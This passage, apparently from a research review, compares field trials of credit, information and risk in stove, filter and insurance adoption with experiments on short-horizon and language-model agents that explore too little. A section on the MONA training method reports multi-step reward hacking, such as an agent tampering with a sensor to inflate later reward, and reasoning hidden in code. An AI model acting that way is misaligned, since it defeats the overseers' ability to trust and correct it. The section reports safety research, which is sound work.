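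*Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2022) tested credit more directly. The study enrolled 1,018 people, 95% of them women, who cooked on traditional charcoal stoves in poor settlements around Nairobi. A better-insulated stove cost $40 in shops and cut charcoal spending by 39%, or $2.28 a week, so it would pay for itself in about 18 weeks and save $237 over two years. People cook on it the same way, and the food tastes as good. Yet people without a loan were willing to pay only $12 on average.

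To measure this, a field officer asked each person the most she would pay for the stove, then opened a sealed envelope containing a random price. She bought the stove at that price if it was no higher than her figure. She had nothing to gain from giving a false figure, because one that was too low could make her miss a price she would have accepted, and one that was too high could commit her to paying more than she wanted.

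Berkouwer and Dean tested three payment plans and three ways of presenting the stove's savings, in nine groups. People either paid immediately or had three months to pay, in weekly or monthly installments, with interest of 1.16% a month. Everyone learned how much the manufacturer expected the stove to save them. About two-thirds also answered text messages about their charcoal spending for a month, wrote down what they would save in each month of the next year and how they would use it, and then spent five minutes thinking about it. Some of these people saw their costs next to the savings when they said how much they would pay for the stove.

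The loan raised average willingness to pay from $12 to $25, but drawing attention to the savings had no effect. More than half of the people who got the attention treatment could also pay over time, so a lack of cash is unlikely to have hidden its effect. This null result is therefore much stronger than one from a trial of attention alone. The trial doesn't test whether missing information matters, though, because even the comparison group heard about the savings, and more than 98% of participants already knew of the stove.

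The trial also rules out the possibility that the loan worked only by sparing people from having to find cash at short notice. Everyone had a month's notice to get cash together, and those without the loan had an extra 12 hours to pay after naming their price. Weekly and monthly deadlines worked equally well, so buyers weren't put off by larger, less frequent payments. But reminding people of their future payments reduced the effect of the loan by $4, or nearly a third. Apparently the loan appealed to people partly because it moved the cost to a time they weren't thinking about.

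Present bias doesn't easily explain how much people were willing to pay with a loan. When the payments and the savings both lie in the future, β discounts them equally, so an otherwise patient buyer with a β of 0.7 should be willing to pay the full shop price of $40. Instead, people offered about as much as the stove would save during the three months of the loan, as one would expect if households had to make each payment from that month's money.

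Berkouwer and Dean conclude that credit constraints keep people from buying. The evidence for some shortage of money is strong, since more than a third of participants had been refused a loan in the past year, and the typical participant could borrow only $10 at short notice. But the median participant had $30 in savings, more than twice what people would pay on average without credit. Some of that money may have been tied up in savings groups, and some was probably kept for emergencies, which families would be unwilling to spend because they worry about risk.

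The loan also gave buyers some protection, because one who stopped paying was supposed to return the stove but faced no other penalty. About 13% of those who bought on credit had paid less than a tenth of what they owed by the end, and field officers recovered only six stoves. A cautious buyer could therefore take the stove knowing that a bad month wouldn't ruin her, and somebody who expected to get away without paying could name a high price. Either response would make credit constraints look more important than they were. The researchers also tried to measure present bias by asking people to divide tedious tasks between dates, but participants seem to have misunderstood the choices.

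### Trying a product before paying

A family can learn from a leaflet what a stove saves on average, but a trial period lets them see what it saves in their own kitchen. *What Impedes Efficient Product Adoption* (Levine and Cotterman, 2021) tested an offer for efficient charcoal stoves in Kampala that combined a free trial, payment over time and the right to return the stove. Uptake was 45%, compared with 5% under the ordinary offer. *What Impedes Efficient Adoption of Products* (Levine, Beltramo and colleagues, 2018) tested the same kind of offer with a wood stove in rural Uganda.

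Some customers in Kampala got only the free trial, and others got only time to pay. *Credit Constraints, Present Bias and Investment in Health* (Guiteras, Levine and colleagues, 2013), which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that each feature alone achieved about half of the total effect. In the notation above, that is roughly 40 − 20 − 20 = 0, so *B* and *E* were about equal. Unlike the imaginary pupils, these customers did not mostly need both remedies. The simplest reading is that some lacked cash and others doubted the stove, though the right to return it complicates the calculation.

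Levine and Cotterman conclude that both liquidity constraints and poor information mattered. But a free trial tests more than information, because it also lowers the risk of buying a dud, postpones payment, and lets a family save money on charcoal before it has to pay for the stove.

In Dhaka, trying a product first made much less difference. Guiteras and colleagues offered ceramic water filters to 400 households in slums where the piped water was unsafe. They gave a random group a two-week free trial, and offered some households a partial or full refund if they returned the filter later. They found no strong evidence that either offer raised demand. Perhaps the free trial failed because two weeks is too short to tell whether a filter has prevented illness, whereas a family can see within days that a stove burns less charcoal. The refund should have reassured families who feared being stuck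 with a bad purchase, so its weak effect suggests that this fear was not the main obstacle. However, the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Paying for filters over time

Payment terms mattered far more. Guiteras and colleagues asked every household the most it would pay under each of several payment plans, then randomly chose one plan and one price to apply. The filter's usual price was about $28.

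| Payment plan | Median amount households would pay |
|---|---|
| Everything on delivery | $9.30 |
| Loan over six months | $17 |
| Loan over about a year | $20 |

At full price, 12% of households would buy if they had to pay all at once, and as many as 45% would buy if they could pay over time. At half price, the figures were 27% and 71%.

To find out whether this was due to impatience or a lack of cash, the researchers also offered layaway plans, in which the household put the same monthly payments into a lockbox but got the filter only when it made the last one. An impatient household should dislike the wait. If it discounted clean water by 17% a month, the median rate the researchers estimate for other spending, a filter that arrived in six months would be worth only 39% as much as one today. Yet almost every household would pay the same under both plans.

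Guiteras and colleagues had not expected this. They infer that households are either short of cash but patient, or impatient about money but not about clean water. Their estimates point to a mixture, in which households discount future ordinary spending heavily and face borrowing costs that rise steeply with the size of the loan. Surveyors asked about amounts per month, so another possibility is that some households settled on a sum they could spare each month and paid little attention to when the filter would come.

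The layaway comparison is a good test of steady impatience but a weak test of present bias. If the present lasts a month and the filter works for a year, β discounts all the clean water except the first month's. With β = 0.7 and no other discounting, a year of clean water that starts today counts as 1 + 11 × 0.7 = 8.7 months' worth. If it starts in six months, it counts as 12 × 0.7 = 8.4. A present-biased household would therefore pay almost as much for a filter on layaway as for one on credit, as these households did.

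The size of the effect is better evidence. Spreading a payment out can increase what this household will pay by at most 43% (a factor of 1/0.7), because the household would still count the cost at 70% even if all of it moved out of the present. The median rose by 115% under the longest loan, which present bias alone could explain only if β were below 0.47. So present bias of the usual strength could explain some of the increase but not most of it.

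A lack of cash doesn't fit the results perfectly either. Households offered more as the loans got longer, but Guiteras and colleagues point out that $15 spread over 90 days is about 17 cents a day, less than 2% of the daily income of a family of five living on $2 each. If such a family can save at all, three months should be enough time to pay, and another four or nine months should make little difference.

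### Insurance paid for at harvest

Casaburi and Willis (2018), in *Time versus State in Insurance*, tested whether farmers turn down insurance because they have to pay for it in advance. They worked with a Kenyan company that bought farmers' crops and could deduct the premium from what it paid them at harvest. The share of farmers who bought the insurance was 5% when they had to pay up front and 72% when they could pay at harvest.

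Both groups could buy protection against the same losses, so the low demand up front can't mean that farmers thought the insurance was worthless. The gap was largest among poorer farmers, as we would expect if they were short of cash. In a further experiment, letting farmers commit to pay one month later raised demand by 21 percentage points. A month's delay does little for a farmer with no money until harvest, but it spares him from paying immediately, so this result points to present bias. Payment at harvest also protects farmers from an insurer that takes the premium and disappears. Casaburi and Willis examined all three explanations, and their results make it unlikely that any one explains the whole gap.

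### Why payment over time appeals to everyone

The same difficulty affects every offer that lets buyers pay later. Suppose a product brings in 36 on average. It costs 30 today, or 10 a month for three months starting next month, and a buyer who pays monthly can return it after the first payment.

| Buyer | Pays 30 today | Pays 10 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Short of cash: has 20 a month to spend | cannot pay | can pay, and **buys** |
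| Averse to risk: has 50, and the product is equally likely to be worth 72 or nothing | ½ ln 92 + ½ ln 20 = 3.76, less than ln 50 = 3.91, so refuses | returns a dud after losing 10: ½ ln 92 + ½ ln 40 = 4.11, so **buys** |
| Present-biased: β = 0.7, and the benefit comes later | −30 + 0.7 × 36 = −4.8, so refuses | 0.7 × (36 − 30) = 4.2, so **buys** |

A researcher who offers only these two plans learns that the price today was a problem, but not why. If the product could not be returned, the risk-averse buyer would drop out and the other two would still buy. Giving everyone a month's notice, as in Nairobi, helps only people who can save in that time. A loan with repayments starting today would appeal less to a present-biased buyer but would still help someone who is short of cash.

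The effect of a loan's repayment terms can be hard to predict. Chowdhury, Smits and Sun (2020), in *Contract Structure, Time Preference, and Technology Adoption*, randomly divided 150 villages in Bangladesh into four groups. Farmers in the first group could get standard microcredit, those in the second could get a loan with a grace period before repayment, and those in the third could choose between the two. The fourth group was a control. On average, the loans had no detectable effect on the use of mechanized irrigation, hybrid seeds or fertilizer. But present-biased farmers adopted more and earned higher profits, mainly with the standard loans. If lack of cash had been the only problem, the grace period should have helped at least as much, because crops bring in nothing until harvest. Perhaps early repayments imposed a discipline that these farmers lacked. The evidence for this comes from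 comparing types of farmer, which is weaker than comparing randomly assigned villages.

### How far the results carry over to schooling and health

These trials establish very little about how the four explanations apply to schooling. Only one dealt with education. It tested an aid form in the United States and shows that help with getting aid can raise college completion where information about the aid doesn't. No trial randomly offered pupils all three of facts about the returns to schooling, a loan and protection against failure. The evidence that lack of money keeps pupils out of school still comes from the Chilean loans and the Ghanaian scholarships, and the evidence that beliefs keep them out comes from Jensen's experiment and those that followed it.

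The stove results are a poor substitute for evidence about secondary school. A stove pays for itself in 18 weeks, and a three-month loan covers most of that time, but the same loan would fall due long before secondary school paid off.

The evidence on health is better, at least for products that families buy. Cash raised demand for shoes in Kenya and time to pay raised demand for filters in Dhaka, but general facts about risk did not raise demand for shoes, soap or vitamins. For a family that already believes a product works, better payment terms are therefore a more promising remedy than more information. This doesn't apply to precautions that cost almost nothing, such as switching to a safe well in Bangladesh, where information alone had a large effect. The health trials don't establish how much of the response to time to pay comes from present bias, though the Dhaka results suggest that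 most of it does not.

The firmest conclusions come from trials of stoves, insurance and seasonal migration. Changing when people paid, or covering the cost of a first attempt, changed behavior by 20 to 67 percentage points or doubled what people would pay. In Bangladesh, telling people about jobs had no measurable effect, and neither did getting people in Nairobi to think about fuel savings. The main exception to the finding that money matters most is Kampala, where a free trial worked about as well as giving people time to pay.

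## What a short horizon does to an artificial agent's investments

Families in Kampala who took a stove home on a free trial were exploring, because they used it partly to find out how much it would save them. An artificial agent has a similar choice whenever it can use a step to learn something instead of earning reward. The agents in this section mostly learn by reinforcement learning: they act, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behavior to collect more. Whether such an agent explores depends heavily on how far into the future its objective counts rewards.

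### How an agent gets a short horizon

The most direct cause is a low discount factor, γ, since a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 steps when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Designers usually choose γ for computational convenience, according to Tannira and Bettencourt.

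An agent with γ = 1 can still be short-sighted if its training episodes are short. Rewards after the end of an episode aren't counted, so training doesn't favor actions whose benefits come later than that. Designers can also score each action separately and train the agent only on that score, which amounts to setting γ to 0. A planner that searches only two or three moves ahead also has a short horizon, whatever its γ.

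An agent with a low discount factor γ isn't underinvesting by its own objective, just as a steadily impatient person isn't by their own preferences. Its behavior counts as underinvestment only by the standard of the designer or user, who values later rewards in full and bears the loss.

### When exploring pays

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step. The safe option gives a reward of 0.6. The risky option gives 1 every time if it is good and 0 every time if it is bad. The chance that it is good, ψ, is 0.4, and a single try reveals which it is.

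Trying the risky option costs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average in that step. With probability 0.4 the agent discovers something that pays 0.4 more than the safe option at every later step, so the information brings in an average of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 a step from then on. The discounted value of that stream is

0.16(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.16γ/(1 − γ),

which exceeds the cost of 0.2 when γ is above 0.2/0.36 = 0.556. For any safe payoff *F* between ψ and 1, the same steps give the rule that Tannira and Bettencourt derive. The agent explores if

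*F* < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

The right-hand side is the risky option's Gittins index, the safe payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between the two.

| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Gittins index | Choice when the safe option pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | safe |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 | safe |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.63 | explores |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.87 | explores |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | explores |

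Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the safe option earns 60, while one that tries the risky option first earns 75.6 on average. Episode length works the same way. Without discounting, an agent should explore with three steps left but not with two, because with two it would give up 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.16.

The threshold is low because the agent learns from one try whether the option is good. If it needed several tries, it would have to be more patient.

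### Why some designers want a short horizon

A designer could recover the lost reward by raising γ. But an agent that optimizes over many steps can learn long plans that nobody wanted, such as tampering with a sensor early so that its later readings produce more reward. Researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, and it is especially worrying if humans can't recognize the plan as harmful.

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that keeps the optimization short-sighted and gets the foresight from an overseer. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current step. That reward combines the ordinary immediate reward with the overseer's approval, which the paper defines as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

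In the example above, an agent with γ = 0 would try the risky option if that earned more than 0.2 in extra approval. An overseer who expects ten more steps would value the information at 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so the agent would explore even though it gives the future no weight. An overseer who doesn't see what the agent could learn would add no approval, and the agent would stay with the safe option. Missing information, now on the overseer's part, can therefore still prevent the investment.

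That dependence on the overseer also makes the method safer. A strategy whose point the overseer can't see earns no extra approval, so the agent gains nothing from pursuing it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. Two used language models in two-step tasks, representing delegated oversight and reasoning hidden in code, and the third was a longer grid-world task about sensor tampering. The method prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, without anyone having to detect it. These tasks are small stand-ins for the real problem, and an agent can still exploit a mistake in how the overseer scores a single step.

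### The four explanations applied to an agent

Each remedy for people has a rough counterpart for agents. The table uses the example to show how each counterpart affects an agent that gives later steps no weight and one that gives them some.

| Change | Agent with γ = 0 | Agent that gives the future some weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct its estimate of ψ from 0.4 to 0.55 | stays with the safe option | **explores**, if γ = 0.5 |
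| Allow three steps instead of two | stays with the safe option | **explores**, if γ = 1 |
| Cut the chance of a shutdown after each step from 50% to 10% | stays with the safe option | **explores**, if γ is otherwise 1 |
| Let it restrict its own later choices | no effect | no effect, if γ is constant |

Correcting ψ to 0.55 raises the Gittins index from 0.57 to 0.71 at γ = 0.5, enough to make the agent explore. At γ = 0 the index equals ψ, so it is still below 0.6 after the correction. Only an estimate above 0.6 would change that agent's choice, and the risky option would then have the higher expected payoff for the current step anyway. The correction changes behavior only if γ is between about 0.19 and 0.56. A more patient agent explores without it.

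Agents can also misjudge the quality of their evidence. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, built agents that run tests before choosing an answer. In one task, they had to identify which of four conditions was present, using tests that were right 80% of the time. Agents that assumed the correct accuracy found the right condition in 97.4% of cases, but those that assumed 90% accuracy stopped testing too early and were right in only 89.0%. These agents invested too little because they overestimated what they had already learned, unlike the Dominican boys, who underestimated what schooling would bring.

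A limit on steps, tool calls or computing time is an artificial agent's counterpart of a credit constraint. Suppose a coding agent has 20 tool calls left and needs 18 to finish its task. Reading the documentation would take 5 more, so even a perfectly patient agent couldn't do both. Raising the limit would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help an agent with γ = 0, which gives no weight to what it would gain from the documentation later.

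A loan can't make that agent value the later payoff either. It would accept a loan of more than 0.2 in immediate reward on condition that it tried the risky option, but only because it gives no weight to the repayment either. For a large enough loan, it would just as readily try an option it knew to be worthless.

An agent's context length, the amount of text it can draw on at one time, is harder to classify. It would be more accurate to call a longer context a resource, since it lets an agent keep what it has learned but doesn't change the weight the agent puts on later rewards. Tannira and Bettencourt instead describe it as a reduction in discounting.

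Limited computing time held back agents in another of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks. In this task, an agent moves around a grid and can check rocks from a distance before collecting them. With 11 rocks, looking three moves ahead took too much computation, so the agents looked only two moves ahead. They typically checked the nearest rock, collected it if it was good, and left. They collected an average of 0.5 good rocks each.

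Risk can have the same effect as a lower γ. An agent that counts all rewards equally but has a 50% chance of being shut down after each step should behave exactly like one with γ = 0.5. In the example, it explores only if that chance is below about 44%. Making a shutdown less likely then works like insurance, although to an observer the agent would look more patient (another case of as-if discounting).

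Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the spread of outcomes doesn't matter unless the designer makes the objective risk-averse. Suppose an agent has three steps and maximizes the average logarithm of its total reward. Exploring gives it a total of 3 with probability 0.4 and 1.2 otherwise, an average of 1.92. The agent prefers the safe option, which gives 1.8, because 0.4 ln 3 + 0.6 ln 1.2 = 0.55 is less than ln 1.8 = 0.59. With four steps it explores, since it has more time to recover from a bad first try.

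Present bias is the only explanation with no counterpart in a short-horizon agent, because an agent with a constant discount factor γ sticks to its plans however low γ is. A designer would have to build the bias in separately.

### Experiments that vary the discount factor

Cooper and Velasquez varied the discount factor γ for two kinds of agent. One optimized only for reward, and the other also got a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. The discount applied to everything after the current step but not to the immediate bonus, so the second kind of agent had some reason to gather information even when it heavily discounted the future.

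In one task the agent chose among four options, the best of which paid 10 and the others 1. It could first inspect any option for 0.5, and each inspection was right 80% of the time. The results over 500 rounds at each γ were:

| γ | With the bonus: inspections | With the bonus: found the best option | Reward only: inspections | Reward only: found the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 | 59% | 2.1 | 64% |
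| 0.95 | 2.1 | 60% | 2.1 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 86% | 2.4 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 5.2 | 86% | 3.5 | 70% |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 did almost nothing for the agent that maximized only reward, and adding the bonus at γ = 0.95 didn't help either. Making both changes raised success by 22 percentage points. Like the pupil who needed both facts and a loan, this agent had two obstacles. It discounted future rewards too heavily, and its two-step search was too short to show what a series of inspections would be worth.

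In their appendix, Cooper and Velasquez show that performance depends on γ both here and in the diagnosis task, although their main text says it is robust to γ. It is robust only in a simpler task with one kind of test. They attribute the sharp change in performance to a horizon too short for the number of inspections needed. That doesn't quite fit, because γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps and the successful agents needed about five. The loss from delay may be a better explanation. If the agent expects to earn about 7, waiting one more step reduces the value of that reward by 0.35 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.07 at γ = 0.99, on top of the inspection fee.

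A larger bonus can make an agent explore too much. When the researchers multiplied the bonus by 100 without discounting, the agent found the best option 99.8% of the time. But it made about 12 inspections, and its average reward after fees fell from 6.27 to 3.78.

The other set of results comes from language models trained to operate software, shop online and carry out household tasks described in text. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, rewarded these agents for exploratory moves that uncovered useful information. They multiplied the value of new information by γ² because an agent needs one step to see something new and another to use it. At γ = 0.5, exploring earns extra reward only if the new information makes the agent's memory more than four times as useful, while at γ = 0.9 an improvement of about 23% is enough.

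When Hua and colleagues raised γ from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1, the average number of steps in the household tasks rose from 12.4 to 22.5 and then to 43.9. The pattern was much the same in the other three sets of tasks. The researchers chose 0.9 because agents with a higher γ collected redundant information that got in the way of good decisions.

In this experiment, γ mainly sets the penalty for exploring, so the results are weak evidence about what a longer horizon would do in general. They do show that trained language-model agents respond strongly to that penalty. Hua and colleagues also taught the agents to return to the previous screen before training them to explore. This is a form of insurance, since an agent loses much less from a failed attempt if it can reverse it.

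### When looking less far ahead works better

Lengthening a very short horizon can make an agent's choices worse. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, an agent can take 10 immediately or choose a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent gives the 50 too little weight and takes the 10. A patient agent also takes the 10, because it gives the later loss nearly full weight. Only an agent in between chooses the path, which pays a total of 0.

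They also compared ten discount factors in three grid-world tasks. The best effective horizon was 16 to 32 steps when the agent had to gather 40 scattered items, but 128 steps when it had to reach a large prize before it disappeared and then collect smaller ones. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps did well when there was one distant goal. Agents that didn't discount were not the best in any of the three tasks.

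An agent with a poor model of the world has a more general reason to plan less far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis analyzed an agent that estimates how the world works from a limited number of observations, then carries out in the real world the plan that looks best according to that estimate. A short planning horizon ignores some rewards that matter, but a long one relies on many predictions in a row, so their errors accumulate, and it allows more plans to look good by luck.

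*POMRL* (2022) restates their upper limit on the loss. Write *H* for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), *H*\* for the longer horizon used to judge the results, and *m* for the number of observations of each action in each situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a simplified version is

loss ≤ (*H*\* − *H*) + *kH*²/√*m*,

where *k* depends on the size of the problem. The first term falls as the agent looks further ahead, and the second rises. Treating *k* as constant, the limit is lowest at *H* = √*m*/(2*k*), as long as that is below *H*\*. With *k* = 1, the best planning horizon is 5 steps with 100 observations and 50 steps with 10,000. (The full version is less tidy, because *k* also grows with the horizon.) This is a worst-case guarantee, but experiments fit the pattern. As *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports, intermediate discount factors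 do best, and the best value rises as the model becomes more accurate.

*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the result to agents that can't see everything relevant, and finds that a shorter horizon can be especially helpful to them. *HaM-World* (2026) tested different planning horizons on four simulated control tasks without retraining the model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual 6, and planning took more than three times as much computation. Looking only a few steps ahead was enough because the planner observed its real position after every step and planned again.

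Poor results over long distances don't always mean the model is bad, though. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained models on a navigation task and found that the one that predicted the next step most accurately was the worst for reaching distant goals. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. With an objective based on time instead of the published one, it reached 98% at both distances. Shortening the horizon would have hidden the flaw in the published objective without fixing it.

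Long horizons can also do harm during training when no model is involved. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained agents to reach goals taken from recorded behavior, and used γ to set how far ahead those goals lay. Agents that learned by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby goals when their training included more distant ones. The researchers attribute this to distant goals revealing little about what to do next. For example, an agent whose goal is to have three objects in their final places could move them in any of six orders. The decline was smaller for agents that learned from rewards.

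Jiang and coauthors' result comes closest to a defense of short-sightedness, but it assumes a fixed set of observations. An agent that can explore can collect more, and it has the most to learn when its model is poor. If its designer uses the same low γ for planning and for deciding whether to explore, the agent may never gather the observations that would make a longer horizon worthwhile.

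## What experiments on language-model agents show

A language-model agent is a program built on a model such as GPT-5. It reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result and picks again. Nobody sets a discount factor γ when deploying such an agent, yet many of these agents settle on one option before they know much about the others.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model hand an arithmetic question to one of two helpers in each of 50 rounds. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the model could learn only from a running tally of their results. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to pick one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it to the end, often the worse one.

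This is less foolish than it looks, because even after 25 tries of each helper, the worse one would be ahead about one time in five, and choosing it loses only one correct answer every ten rounds. The models also rarely went back to check, which is a stronger sign of a problem. A standard algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which gives extra weight to options it has seldom tried, mostly ended up favoring the better helper.

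Researchers have tried remedies much as economists did with people. They have given agents better information, told them how long they have, changed which behavior is rewarded in training, and allowed them more steps.

### Choosing chemistry experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, describe what goes wrong in the most detail. They asked five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to choose experiments on seven datasets, for example to find the best protein variant or reaction conditions. Each search ran for ten rounds of 3 to 10 experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. No search could test more than a tenth of the candidates. The prompt stated how many rounds and experiments remained, so a model had no reason to behave as if the search were about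 to end.

Statistical programs for this kind of search estimate how good each untested candidate is and how uncertain that estimate is. Some deliberately pick uncertain candidates. The language models beat the best of these programs on two datasets, but no version of the language models clearly beat the programs' average performance across all seven.

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, classify it. Exploration came up in 92% of the passages. The models usually acted on their exploratory ideas, 94% of which included at least one ingredient or setting that the models then tested.

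Yet the models' choices stayed close to what they had already tested. Only one comparison program stayed closer, and it just changes one component of the best candidate so far. When a model's reasoning put more weight on exploring, its experiments were no newer or rarer than usual.

A model can try new things and still explore very little. One of the datasets contains 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. A model that tries a new ligand and changes nothing else is exploring in a sense, but only 21 combinations differ from any given one in a single component. The most informative combinations may differ in several components.

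Wrong beliefs also played a part. The best ligand for that reaction is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it in 5.6% of its experiments when it saw the real names, and in 48.5% when it saw meaningless labels instead. With the real names it mostly chose X-Phos, a famous ligand that appears 435 times in two large collections of training text, neither of which mentions CgMe-PPh. The Dominican boys' mistake about schooling had a similar source. But three of the five models showed no clear bias against CgMe-PPh, and the models stayed close to tested candidates even with meaningless labels, so wrong beliefs about chemistry can't be the main cause.

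The models also made too much of each new result. Write *b*ₜ for the probability a model gives, after round *t*, to some ingredient being part of the best candidate. A rational agent's beliefs satisfy

E[*b*ₜ₊₁ | what it knows at *t*] = *b*ₜ,

because an agent that expected to raise its estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Akke and colleagues checked whether high estimates tended to fall in the next round and low ones to rise, which would mean that earlier results had moved the model too far. They did, for every model. (The check needs a correction for errors in reading beliefs from text. Without one, even a perfectly rational agent fails, since an estimate that the reader records too high will usually look lower next time.) An agent that treats a few results as conclusive has little reason to test further, and Cooper and Velasquez's agents that overrated their tests also stopped too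 early.

### Adding an uncertainty estimate and removing the history

To test whether the models explored badly because they couldn't tell which candidates were uncertain, the researchers gave them a tool that ran one of the statistical programs and could rank candidates by expected value and uncertainty. The models' choices moved about halfway toward those of the programs designed to explore uncertain candidates. Once they had the tool, reasoning that put more weight on exploration went with newer and rarer choices. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, but the models still explored less than the tool would have by itself.

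The researchers then removed the list of past results from the prompt, though the tool still learned from those results. The model now favored uncertain candidates about as strongly as Thompson sampling, a method that picks each candidate with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

In this version the researchers had also switched off the tool's filters, which let a model exclude candidates it judged unpromising. They tested the two changes separately in a follow-up with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the history produced nearly the whole effect, and switching off the filters produced very little. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are "context-sticky", meaning that they choose candidates similar to those already listed in the prompt. A critic could reply that a model with no results to look at has to rely on the tool, so some of the extra exploration may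 come from the tool.

Asking the models to explore did little. One group of prompts told them to consider every candidate and how it might reduce uncertainty. The models became slightly less inclined to avoid uncertain candidates, but their choices were no newer or rarer. Choi and colleagues found instructions just as ineffective when several models consulted one another. Models told to balance trying new peers against relying on good ones often did worse than picking peers at random. A simple algorithm with the same information did much better, so the models lacked a good rule for using that information.

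Akke and colleagues call the failure a competence gap rather than a preference, because the models try to explore but can't tell which experiments would be most informative. The tool's partial success and the failure of the instructions both support this. The evidence that the models were trying to explore is weaker, because it comes from their written reasoning, which may not have determined their choices. Other models classified the passages much as GPT-5 mini did, but this agreement shows only that the text is clear.

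There is also little evidence that the models lost anything by exploring less. Neither the tool nor removing the history reliably led to better candidates. Staying close to a good candidate works well on some datasets, and seven datasets are too few to tell whether more exploration helps on the others. The experiment clearly shows that the models explored less than their reasoning suggested, but it does not show that they underinvested.

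### Telling the agent how long it has

An agent that expects only a few more turns has good reason not to explore. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mistake about the number of turns could explain low exploration. The agent buys equipment within a budget without knowing how well each product works. It has 100 attempts and gets feedback on its purchase plan after each one. The researchers measured exploration by how many different plans the agent tried.

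They ran the test in March 2025 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the least exploratory of the models they had tried that don't reason at length before answering. The table gives the share of distinct plans at three levels of difficulty:

| What the prompt added | Basic | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 46% | 35% |
| The agent has 100 attempts | 23% | 26% | 41% |
| The agent has 100 attempts, and only its best plan counts | 28% | 29% | 52% |

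Neither addition raised exploration consistently. Scores were lower with both additions at every level, though chance could explain this. If the message changed the model's belief about the horizon, a mistake about the horizon can't be the whole reason it explored so little. But the researchers didn't check what the model expected before or after the message, so its belief may not have changed.

The last row also tests a form of insurance. When only the best plan counts, a failed attempt carries no penalty, so an agent that had been avoiding bad results should try more plans. The agent did try more plans at the hard level, but with only 12 runs in each cell, this is weak evidence that risk explains underinvestment.

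Newer models explored more in the same task. At the medium and hard levels, o4-mini tried a larger share of distinct plans than o3-mini, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro tried more than o4-mini. All had the same instructions, in which thorough exploration was described as "critical". But agents that explored more did not clearly score higher, so Fish and colleagues treat exploration as a tendency that differs between models rather than a skill.

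The two studies measure different things, so that result may not contradict the idea of a competence gap. Counting distinct plans shows how often an agent tries something new, while the chemistry experiments measured how far its choices were from what it had already tested. In their notes on the hard purchasing tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often described small adjustments to earlier plans. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, described swapping many units of one product for many of another. Performance may depend more on choosing the right new plans than on trying many of them.

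### Working out the right move and not making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied older and smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model had 50 tries at a row of buttons with different average rewards. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four and the larger two tried 6.5 on average, and they seldom tried a new one after the first ten steps. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. The largest mostly avoided that mistake but stuck with the best button it had found.

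The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed the right one after a correct calculation only 21% of the time. Usually it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper puts this at 58% in one place and 64% in another.)

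The model calculated what to do and then chose something else within a single response, so it had no earlier plan to abandon. In that respect it differs from the Kenyan farmers who planned to use fertilizer and later didn't, although its behavior also looks present-biased. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the models' habit of repeating frequent buttons comes from their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. The preference for buttons already tried may have a similar origin.

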